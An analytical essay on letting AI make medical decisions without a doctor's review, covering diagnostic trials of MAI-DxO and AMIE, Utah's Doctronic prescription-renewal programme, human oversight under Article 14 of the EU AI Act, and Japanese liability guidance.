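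Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there, because no patient in the difficult Microsoft cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. This is a serious gap for a system meant to work unsupervised, because most people who see a family doctor don't have a rare disease. The chest X-ray studies showed that the same software can have very different error rates in a hospital and in a health check.

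A simulated case also ends with the diagnosis, so no patient undergoes treatment. An unnecessary biopsy costs the player money but can't cause bleeding. There is also no follow-up visit, where doctors in practice catch many diagnostic mistakes by noticing that a patient isn't improving. The physicians in the experiments risked nothing by being wrong. A doctor who could be sued might accept an AI's advice more readily, as a defense if the decision is challenged, or might order extra tests whatever the AI advised.

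Safety also depends on what happens to the patients the system gets wrong, which accuracy on test cases does not measure. MAI-DxO misdiagnosed about 51 of the 304 difficult cases. Some of those answers may have been close enough to lead to useful treatment, while others could have killed the patient. In the Danish chest X-ray study, when the software and the radiologists missed the same number of abnormal images, the software's misses were more often critical.

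Google tested a medical chatbot, AMIE, under more realistic conditions between April and November 2025. AMIE interviewed patients of Beth Israel Deaconess online before an urgent primary care appointment, and 98 of them completed both the conversation and the visit. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, none needed stopping, though the supervising physicians noted one invented statement and gave a clinical clarification in five cases.

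Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that AMIE's first suggestion matched the doctors' eventual diagnosis in 56 percent of cases, and that one of its first seven suggestions did in 90 percent. Its treatment plans were less practical and less cost-effective than the physicians', but it had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination. One clinician worried that AMIE had frightened a patient by mentioning lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility. Even a medically correct list of possible diagnoses can do some harm if the patient reads it before a doctor has explained it.

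None of the 98 conversations was stopped for safety reasons, which is encouraging, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints. Because a physician was watching and a visit followed, the study couldn't measure what would have happened if these patients had relied on AMIE's answer alone.

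Microsoft's next study, also at Beth Israel Deaconess, will have the same limit. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This should show how well the system works with real patients, including some who have nothing seriously wrong. Because doctors will still decide on the treatment, patients will be safer than with an unsupervised system, but researchers will learn less about how such a system would affect patients.

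## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah has approved a plan to phase doctors out of some prescription renewals, whereas doctors remain in charge of treatment throughout the hospital studies of AMIE and MAI-DxO. The plan covers an AI system from Doctronic, a company known for a chatbot that answers health questions. The system renews prescriptions for people who take medicines long term. At first a doctor approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, the system may later send renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

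Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed a waiver. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can set aside state rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, gave the company 12 months. The state announced the programme on 6 January 2026. The waiver doesn't cover federal law, which technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

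### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The original list had 192 drugs. Some, such as vitamin D, carry little risk, and many are common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes or depression. A few are riskier, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

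The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug for which recent blood tests are relevant. The list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum gives as examples of such drugs.

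To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label, matches the name and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal.

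The system must hand the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is too complex or suggests that the drug is causing harm. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

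The pharmacist receives a prescription that is marked as coming from an AI system and carries a doctor's name, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the named doctor may have approved the renewal directly or only the protocol the AI follows. Once prescriptions are no longer checked before they are sent, the name will therefore identify who is formally responsible, but won't mean that anyone has looked at the case. The agreement promises that the state won't discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber.

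### How the doctor's check ends

Under the original agreement, doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals reached a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they would check 5 to 10 percent each month. Two other companies in Utah have similar plans. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and writing first prescriptions for creams and gels. The information on Legion comes from the Utah Department of Commerce, and the information on Nolla comes from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

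| Company | Doctor checks before dispatch | Doctor checks afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original plan | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

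Under the first version of Doctronic's plan, prior checks could end after 250 patients, counted across all 192 drugs on the list. If each patient renewed one drug, that would average 1.3 cases per drug. The system could have started renewing blood thinners without a prior check after renewing almost only blood pressure tablets. The state has since changed the rule, so that each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, as well as the office's approval, before the system may renew that group without a prior check.

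This is a clear improvement, but 250 renewals is still a small sample. If doctors found none of them dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2 percent. A group can also include drugs with different risks. The original list put flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, in the same class as ordinary blood pressure tablets.

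In the first stage, Doctronic's system is a decision aid. In the second stage the software may not change, and doctors still review every case, but the system becomes unsupervised because the patient may already have taken the tablets by the time a doctor does so. A doctor who reviewed the case within hours could often still prevent harm, since many of these drugs do damage slowly, but a weekly review like Nolla's gives less protection.

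Pharmacists complicate this classification because they see every prescription before the patient gets the drug. They may notice a dangerous combination of drugs or remember that a customer has been ill. But the state designed the programme to change their work as little as possible, so they don't take over the doctor's task of deciding whether the treatment is still right.

### Results and objections

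Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22.

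The 97 percent figure favors the AI because only the disagreements went to a second doctor, which could raise the score but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on the information the AI had collected, so they could have missed the same things. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and doesn't give the total number of renewals. The 91 percent figure is well below the 98 percent that Legion has to reach, although the two companies may calculate their scores differently. Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of benchmark but sets no minimum score.

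The AI passed the other 28 percent of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought it was right to do so in 69 percent of the clinical cases and overly cautious in the rest. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would save doctors' time but probably let more dangerous cases through, as with a looser threshold for ChestLink.

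The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* contains the state's most detailed safety statement, which dates from about three months after the launch. By then nobody had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found that people might be able to deliberately misuse the system in some ways. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm blocks prevented the system from supplying controlled drugs, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has since begun an independent review of the results.

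In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. This was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, which are the purpose of the programme. The board and the office have since formed a working group, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

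National medical groups are also wary. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own.

The state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, from the list of drugs Doctronic can renew. In May the office had also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Its published list of contract changes doesn't include these checks, though Doctronic may have adopted them separately.

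The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company could not "be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Companies in the programme may no longer disclaim liability so broadly, and must either carry insurance or set aside their own funds to cover harm caused by the AI.

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic's system was therefore still a decision aid, although much of the debate already treats it as autonomous. The first 12 months ended that month, and any extension requires a new state decision.

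Utah is expanding the approach. Nolla's service began on 5 October, and the state has approved a second general renewal system, from August AI. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its other founder, Matt Pavelle, has said Texas and Wyoming have similar waiver schemes.

### A federal bill to make AI a prescriber

Utah's programme keeps a doctor's name on each prescription. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress, would let AI itself qualify as a "practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs". The system would need authorisation from the state concerned and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. The FDA already authorises devices such as the autonomous eye test, but it had cleared no autonomous prescribing service when *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field.

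If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, a state could keep AI from prescribing by withholding its own authorisation.

### What clinicians would accept

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the others nurse practitioners. Support for AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off was low. For renewals of low-risk drugs, the category closest to most of Doctronic's work, 23.5 percent supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14 percent for patients with them. At most 5 percent supported it for new prescriptions or for renewals of high-risk drugs.

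The survey then described a system that sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95 percent of the decisions it makes with 95 percent confidence are correct. An overconfident system might be right in only 80 percent of those decisions, and would issue many wrong prescriptions without a clinician's review.

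Two-thirds of the clinicians surveyed (67.4 percent) said they wouldn't permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation. They also rated systems with calibrated and uncalibrated escalation against one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for safety) to 5 (much better). The calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so clinicians thought a badly calibrated safeguard was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it. Only 5.3 percent wanted AI companies to set the threshold for escalation. Doctronic would more or less do that by tuning its system, though the state has to approve its benchmarks.

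After a handover, the information a clinician should see depends on why the AI is unsure. When several treatments were reasonable, 71 percent wanted a comparison of the options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 37 percent wanted a comparison, and 47 percent wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. Withholding a recommendation in that case makes sense as a protection against automation bias, since the clinician could be misled by a guess made when the AI is least reliable.

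LaRocco and colleagues presented respondents with four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug newly prescribed by AI, and asked them to rate the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, respondents held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient in all four cases. The gap between these two groups was smallest when the AI had low confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with its decision. Patients got the least blame, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

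LaRocco and colleagues' survey can't establish their conclusion that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI shows how confident it is. In the cases where the AI disclosed its confidence, a clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, so respondents may simply have blamed the clinician for approving it. When a clinician had approved the prescription, the AI's confidence changed the clinician's share of the blame by only 0.16 points.

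Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. The survey is useful evidence of what would make clinicians cooperate, but it doesn't measure whether escalation makes patients safer. LaRocco and colleagues also argue that a system with these safeguards would resemble supervised software more than an autonomous agent. That is true of the cases it escalates, but if it sent the other 72 percent straight to the pharmacy, it would still be unsupervised for those patients, as ChestLink is when it clears an X-ray.

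### Access to medicine or a doctor's veto

The case for letting the system act alone is that people go without medicine when renewing a prescription is difficult. The state's memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, and a survey in which 22 percent of adults in Utah had no primary care provider. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035, which could worsen the shortage.

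AI renewals could prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription filled, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. An AI renewal does little for those patients, or for people who forget their tablets or stop taking them because of side effects.

A better argument for the system is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Every patient using Doctronic's system at least gets questions about side effects and other drugs.

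The safety argument for letting a doctor veto a renewal is that the patient's condition may have changed without the patient knowing. Failing kidneys, for example, can make a familiar dose dangerous without causing symptoms. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI can't. The memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that neither a dispensing record nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures that history.

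But a doctor who sees only what the AI has collected can't measure blood pressure either. In the first five months, second reviewers mostly disagreed with the first doctor's requests for more information, so the veto may have added more delay than safety for some patients. Access to medical records would probably make a bigger difference than a doctor's approval.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's records or give the patient a free video appointment with a clinician. It instead recommended that the company only encourage patients to choose one of these, because a strict rule might exclude people without a regular doctor. But those people could also have taken the free appointment, which weakens this reason. The only patients the rule would clearly have excluded are those who had no records the company could obtain and refused the appointment.

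## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

Utah allowed AI prescribing by waiving a state rule for one company. In the EU, companies will have to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Article 14 probably doesn't ban unsupervised systems from medicine, but its wording can be read either way, and neither the EU's courts nor the European Commission has settled how it applies to software built to work without supervision.

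### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act's high-risk class covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI has to meet two conditions to qualify by the product route. It must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must be of a kind that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. (Some laws let makers assess their own products if they follow official standards, but using that option doesn't take the AI out of the class.)

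An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, like a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone steps into its cell. It is also one if its failure would endanger people, even if it has another purpose. Software that tunes the flame in a gas boiler for efficiency therefore counts if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but software that learns when a household wants heating doesn't, because a fault would only cause discomfort or a higher bill.

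Neither condition depends on whether a person checks the output. Lane assistance is one of the Commission's examples of a safety component, although a driver supervises it. Software that provides information for a diagnosis normally needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules, so the X-ray program ChestLink and the eye test IDx-DR count as high-risk.

The company that develops an AI system, called the provider, decides for itself whether the system is high-risk. It must base this on the system's intended purpose, as described in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes them, so a chatbot maker couldn't advertise diagnoses and 'exclude' them in its terms. Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*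 adds that components which jointly influence a decision count as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting an AI agent into modules that each look harmless.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital) to carry out, or do both.

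The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

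A further rule requires the oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names one. They point out that the provider has the duty to make people aware of this bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where the provider has little control over workload or motivation. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't give more time to a radiologist who has four seconds per image. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that bias distorted a decision, a regulator would have to know what an unbiased person would have decided.

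Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't mention time, though "support" could include it. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. Fines for breaking the rules for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

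### The strict and the proportionate reading

On the strict reading, a person must be able to intervene while the system operates, but nobody has to approve decisions beforehand. This reading is based on the stop function and on the power to override the output "in any particular situation", which someone who sees only monthly statistics could hardly use. A human on the loop would be enough, provided that this person could notice an error and act in time. Dennstädt and colleagues seem to favour something similar, since their guide for hospitals aims to keep clinical judgment as the primary safeguard for patients.

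On the proportionate reading, fleet-level oversight can be enough if the risks and the context allow it. The period in which a system is "in use" can mean the years a hospital runs the software rather than the seconds it spends on one image. Since the five powers apply only as appropriate, a provider may limit one that would do more harm than good. For example, the Commission gives AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown as an example of a safety component. An operator who could easily override that shutdown might cause an explosion.

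Article 14 also has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The lawmakers required a human check of every result for only this kind of system, which shows that the decisions of other high-risk systems can take effect unreviewed. This doesn't refute the strict reading, under which a person need only be able to intervene.

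The rule about autonomy supports both sides, because it could mean that a highly autonomous system needs a different kind of oversight or that it needs more. A European Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier also supports both, accepting that keeping a human in the loop "is not feasible in all cases" but still calling for meaningful human oversight of high-risk systems.

The proportionate reading seems better, mainly because Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risk. If a person can't improve on the system's decisions, requiring that someone be able to intervene won't reduce the risk and may increase it. Oversight still has to be effective on either reading, so a hospital that collects logs nobody reads would fail to comply.

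### Applying Article 14 to the X-ray software and the eye test

At the Lithuanian clinics that use ChestLink for health checks, the examining doctor can act on a "normal" report at once. With the eye test, a family doctor receives the result. These doctors have most of the five powers, at least on paper:

| Power | Examining doctor with ChestLink | Family doctor with the eye test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | Crashes and odd patterns, but probably not a missed tumour | Repeated failed photographs, but not a missed bleed |
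| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, with training | Yes, with training |
| Interpret the output | Yes | Yes, there are only two results |
| Override | Yes, by asking a radiologist | Yes, by referring the patient anyway |
| Stop | Yes, the clinic can return to radiologists | Yes, the clinic can return to referrals |

They lack the information to know when to use these powers. A family doctor may still refer a patient who has a negative result but complains of blurred vision. That is a safeguard, but early retinopathy usually causes no symptoms.

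Neither arrangement seems to satisfy the strict reading, because oversight that can't detect the most dangerous error is hardly effective. To satisfy it, ChestLink would need oversight by someone who can read the image, as in Leiden, where a physician validates each result. Oxipit attributes that check partly to the AI Act, although the Act's duties for medical devices don't begin until August 2028.

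The eye test would need a specialist to look at the negative photographs, though not immediately. Article 14 includes the power to reverse an output, and because retinopathy progresses slowly, a specialist who read the photographs within a month could usually still call a missed patient back in time. A collapsed lung missed on a chest X-ray may need to be caught the same day.

On the proportionate reading, large enough audits could be enough oversight for both products. A small clinic's own audit would find too few mistakes to be informative. Suppose the software's users judged it on 1,000 rereads and suspended it after four mistakes. If its error rate were 1 in 1,250, as in the Emirati visa screening, they would suspend it needlessly about 1 percent of the time. If mistakes became ten times as common, they would suspend it 96 percent of the time. At 50 rereads a month, one clinic would need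 20 months to complete the audit, but 20 clinics could complete it in one. Fleet-level oversight by a single small clinic therefore probably isn't effective in the Act's sense, but a shared programme could be.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, separately restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, so a clinic could probably still offer either test to patients who gave it.

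### Why vehicles are treated differently

Article 14 would be much harder to apply to cars, because a remote supervisor can't intervene in time when a driverless taxi has half a second to brake. The EU has avoided the problem by not applying Article 14 to them. The annex that lists the product laws puts medical devices in Section A, and AI in those products has to meet the Act's requirements directly. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. Their AI can still be high-risk, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to it.

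Vehicles already had their own approval system, and the EU wants to add the AI requirements to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says the laws in Section B are expected to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". An adapted version of Article 14 may therefore eventually apply to cars.

For now, the main EU rules for driverless cars are in a 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The maker must show that the system can do all the driving within its operational design domain and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Authorities also assess how the maker manages safety, and the maker must report on how its vehicles perform after approval. National traffic law still determines where the vehicles may operate.

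This is largely fleet-level oversight, and EU law accepts it for self-driving vehicles, which can kill within seconds. It would be odd to rule it out for an eye test whose mistakes take months to do harm. But a regulator might reasonably ask for more oversight of the eye test, because a specialist could check the photographs, whereas nobody could check a taxi's braking in time.

### The law in December 2026

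The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. Article 14 itself did not change. These are the main dates still to come:

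| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines to help makers of regulated products comply |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decisions on where product laws make the Act's duties redundant |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in Section A products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

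A company that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the EU market before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. ChestLink has been on the market since 2022, so Oxipit might be able to sell the current version after August 2028 without satisfying Article 14. The device rules would still apply, and public clinics may fall under the 2030 deadline if they count as public authorities. The exemption makes sense for a lift, whose design may stay the same for decades, but for software it gives companies a reason to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

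The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into the device laws so that makers would have one procedure. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel, and MedTech Europe, the industry association, reports that the Council's position prevailed. As a compromise, the Commission can limit duties that the device laws already cover equally well. It could limit Article 14 this way, but only if it finds an equivalent requirement of human oversight in the device laws.

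The question is open again because the EU is also revising those laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would leave very little of the Act applying to them, according to Hogan Lovells. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It also wants rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in hospitals and clinics. The full Parliament should vote in mid-December, and negotiations with the Council can then begin. Article 14 may therefore never apply directly to ChestLink or the eye test.

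In May the Commission published draft guidelines to help companies work out whether their systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance on how to meet the Act's duties for such systems will come separately.

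### What doctors' groups and the industry want

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* welcomes the later dates as "a pragmatic necessity" and supports the Parliament's plan for a single procedure. It argues that the plan would not have weakened the Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) also reports the association's concern that the classification guidelines leave the law uncertain for devices that combine AI with ordinary rule-based software.

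Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that people must trust that medical AI is safe and reliable before they will use it. It cites the Standing Committee of European Doctors, whose response to the Omnibus proposals in February called for "credibility of digital regulations in Europe".

The industry's objection to duplication is reasonable, since filling in two sets of documents doesn't make a device safer. One set of rules could protect patients just as well if it contained an oversight requirement as strong as Article 14. But the Commission hasn't written the tailored rules yet, so doctors and patients would be giving up Article 14 without being able to read its replacement.

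### The case for never allowing full autonomy

Some people would go further than Article 14 and keep a person in charge of every high-risk task. Their main argument is that a test measures errors only on the cases someone chose for it, so the results don't predict how a system behaves in new conditions. Conditions can change later, as when fireworks disrupted Waymo's taxis, and the software's confidence may not drop when they do. A person understands more about the world and may see that something is wrong.

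A few unfamiliar cases can raise the error rate a lot. Suppose that software makes 1 mistake in 1,000 familiar cases, but 2 percent of cases in actual use are of a kind the test left out, and it gets one in five of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 5 in 1,000, five times the test result. Nobody knows beforehand how many such cases there will be, so the test can't show that the system is safe enough to use unsupervised.

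Several failures of driverless taxis fit this argument. Waymo's cars, for example, had driven many millions of miles before they began entering closed freeway lanes. Article 14 reflects the same concern by directing human oversight at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

Human oversight relies on the doubtful assumption that a supervisor will notice unfamiliar cases. If a supervisor caught half the software's mistakes in those cases but also overrode 2 percent of its right answers across all cases, review would prevent 2 errors per 1,000 decisions and add about 20. Review would help only if the supervisor concentrated on the unfamiliar cases, which a person or a system would first have to identify. New conditions also affect decision aids, because a test of doctors using AI gives little evidence of how they will perform together on a new kind of patient.

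The argument is therefore a stronger case for limiting autonomy than for banning it. A company can restrict the system to conditions it has tested, have it pass doubtful cases to a person, and expand its use gradually while auditing the results. A ban makes more sense for a new task where an error does immediate, irreversible harm that a competent person could prevent, and where nobody knows how to recognise the cases the software can't handle.

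### Supervisors in name only

A ban on full autonomy can also lead a hospital to assign a supervisor who has too little time or information to find the system's mistakes. Patients are then no safer, though they may believe that someone has checked their results. When something goes wrong, the company and the hospital can blame the supervisor. In the Japanese mock trial, the court accepted that drivers naturally lose alertness but still assigned the driver 60 percent of the responsibility. Who pays damages depends on negligence law and the EU's Product Liability Directive, but a supervisor can lose a job or a licence whatever the court decides.

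Requiring human supervision may also give makers less reason to improve their products. If the law had required family doctors to sign each result of the eye test, the test's maker would have had an excuse to leave liability with the doctors instead of accepting it by contract.

The AI Act partly answers this objection, because it requires effective oversight and makes deployers give supervisors authority and support. A radiologist who has four seconds per image could cite those duties when asking for more time. Without a legal requirement for supervision, the hospital might remove the radiologist. But the duties will protect supervisors only if regulators check working conditions as well as job descriptions.

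Hospitals could test human oversight by mixing X-rays with known abnormalities into the images that the software has supposedly cleared, and counting how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor misses most of them, the hospital should change the working conditions or treat the system as unsupervised and audit it accordingly.

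## Liability when no person made the decision, in Britain, Japan and the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce risks before anyone is harmed, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. That right often depends on negligence law, which judges human decisions. A court asks whether someone could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care to avoid it. After an ordinary crash, it can examine what the driver saw and did, but a driverless taxi has no driver, and the engineers who trained its software made their choices long before the crash.

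Victims can still try to show that a company was careless in designing, testing or running the system. But even careful companies will release software that sometimes injures people, and many victims would then get nothing. In the cases about supervised driving, a court could at least divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer.

Japan is trying to adapt its existing negligence law, Britain has passed special laws for self-driving cars, and the EU has extended product liability to software.

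### Japan's two classes of AI

In April 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which applies existing law to seven hypothetical cases. The guidance creates no new rules, and courts don't have to follow it. But Japanese courts have decided few cases about AI, so companies and lawyers have little else to rely on.

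METI divides AI into two classes according to how people use it. "Assistive/supportive" AI helps a person who makes the final decision. "Dependable/substitutive" AI replaces some or all of a person's judgement, and its users rely on its output.

With assistive AI, a court judges the user by the final human decision. Following the AI's advice neither excuses a careless decision nor makes it worse. In METI's first case, a delivery driver on a tight schedule follows an AI's route onto a narrow road unfit for large vehicles and runs off it. The AI worked from maps and traffic data, while the driver could see the road. The driver is therefore probably negligent, and the employer has to pay. The AI's developer would probably owe nothing, because it had warned that drivers must check the road themselves.

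METI supports this with a 2018 ruling by the Fukushima District Court. A driver had followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road, where trees scratched the car, and then sued the system's manufacturers. The court rejected the claim because no navigation system could have current information on the condition of every road, the driver was in the best position to check, and the manufacturers had told drivers on the screen and in the manual to go by what they saw.

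This reasoning is convincing when the person can see something the machine can't detect, but less so for a family doctor who can't read the retinal photograph that the software has assessed. METI partly allows for this by saying that if users can't easily foresee or control a risk, the developer may have to build in safeguards as well as explain the AI's limits.

For substitutive AI, METI looks to rulings on cash machines. In 1993 and 2003, Japan's Supreme Court considered withdrawals by people who had used someone else's card or passbook with the right PIN. Because no bank clerk had decided to make the payments, the court asked whether the bank had taken enough care in setting up and running the whole system, including by telling customers that such withdrawals were possible.

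In the same way, METI would judge the user of substitutive AI by how well the user set up and ran the process around it. A hospital, for example, would have to choose suitable software, involve people where the software is weak, and check that its accuracy doesn't decline. A hospital that did all this wouldn't also have to catch every wrong output.

This is generous to users, so METI sets two conditions. There must be a need to leave the decision to the AI because it brings benefits that are hard to get with a person involved, such as handling a huge volume of work. The AI must also be at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same job, although some human help can bring the process as a whole up to that level. As better systems spread, courts may compare an AI with those systems instead of with a person. If an AI doesn't meet these conditions, the user may have a duty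 to keep a person involved.

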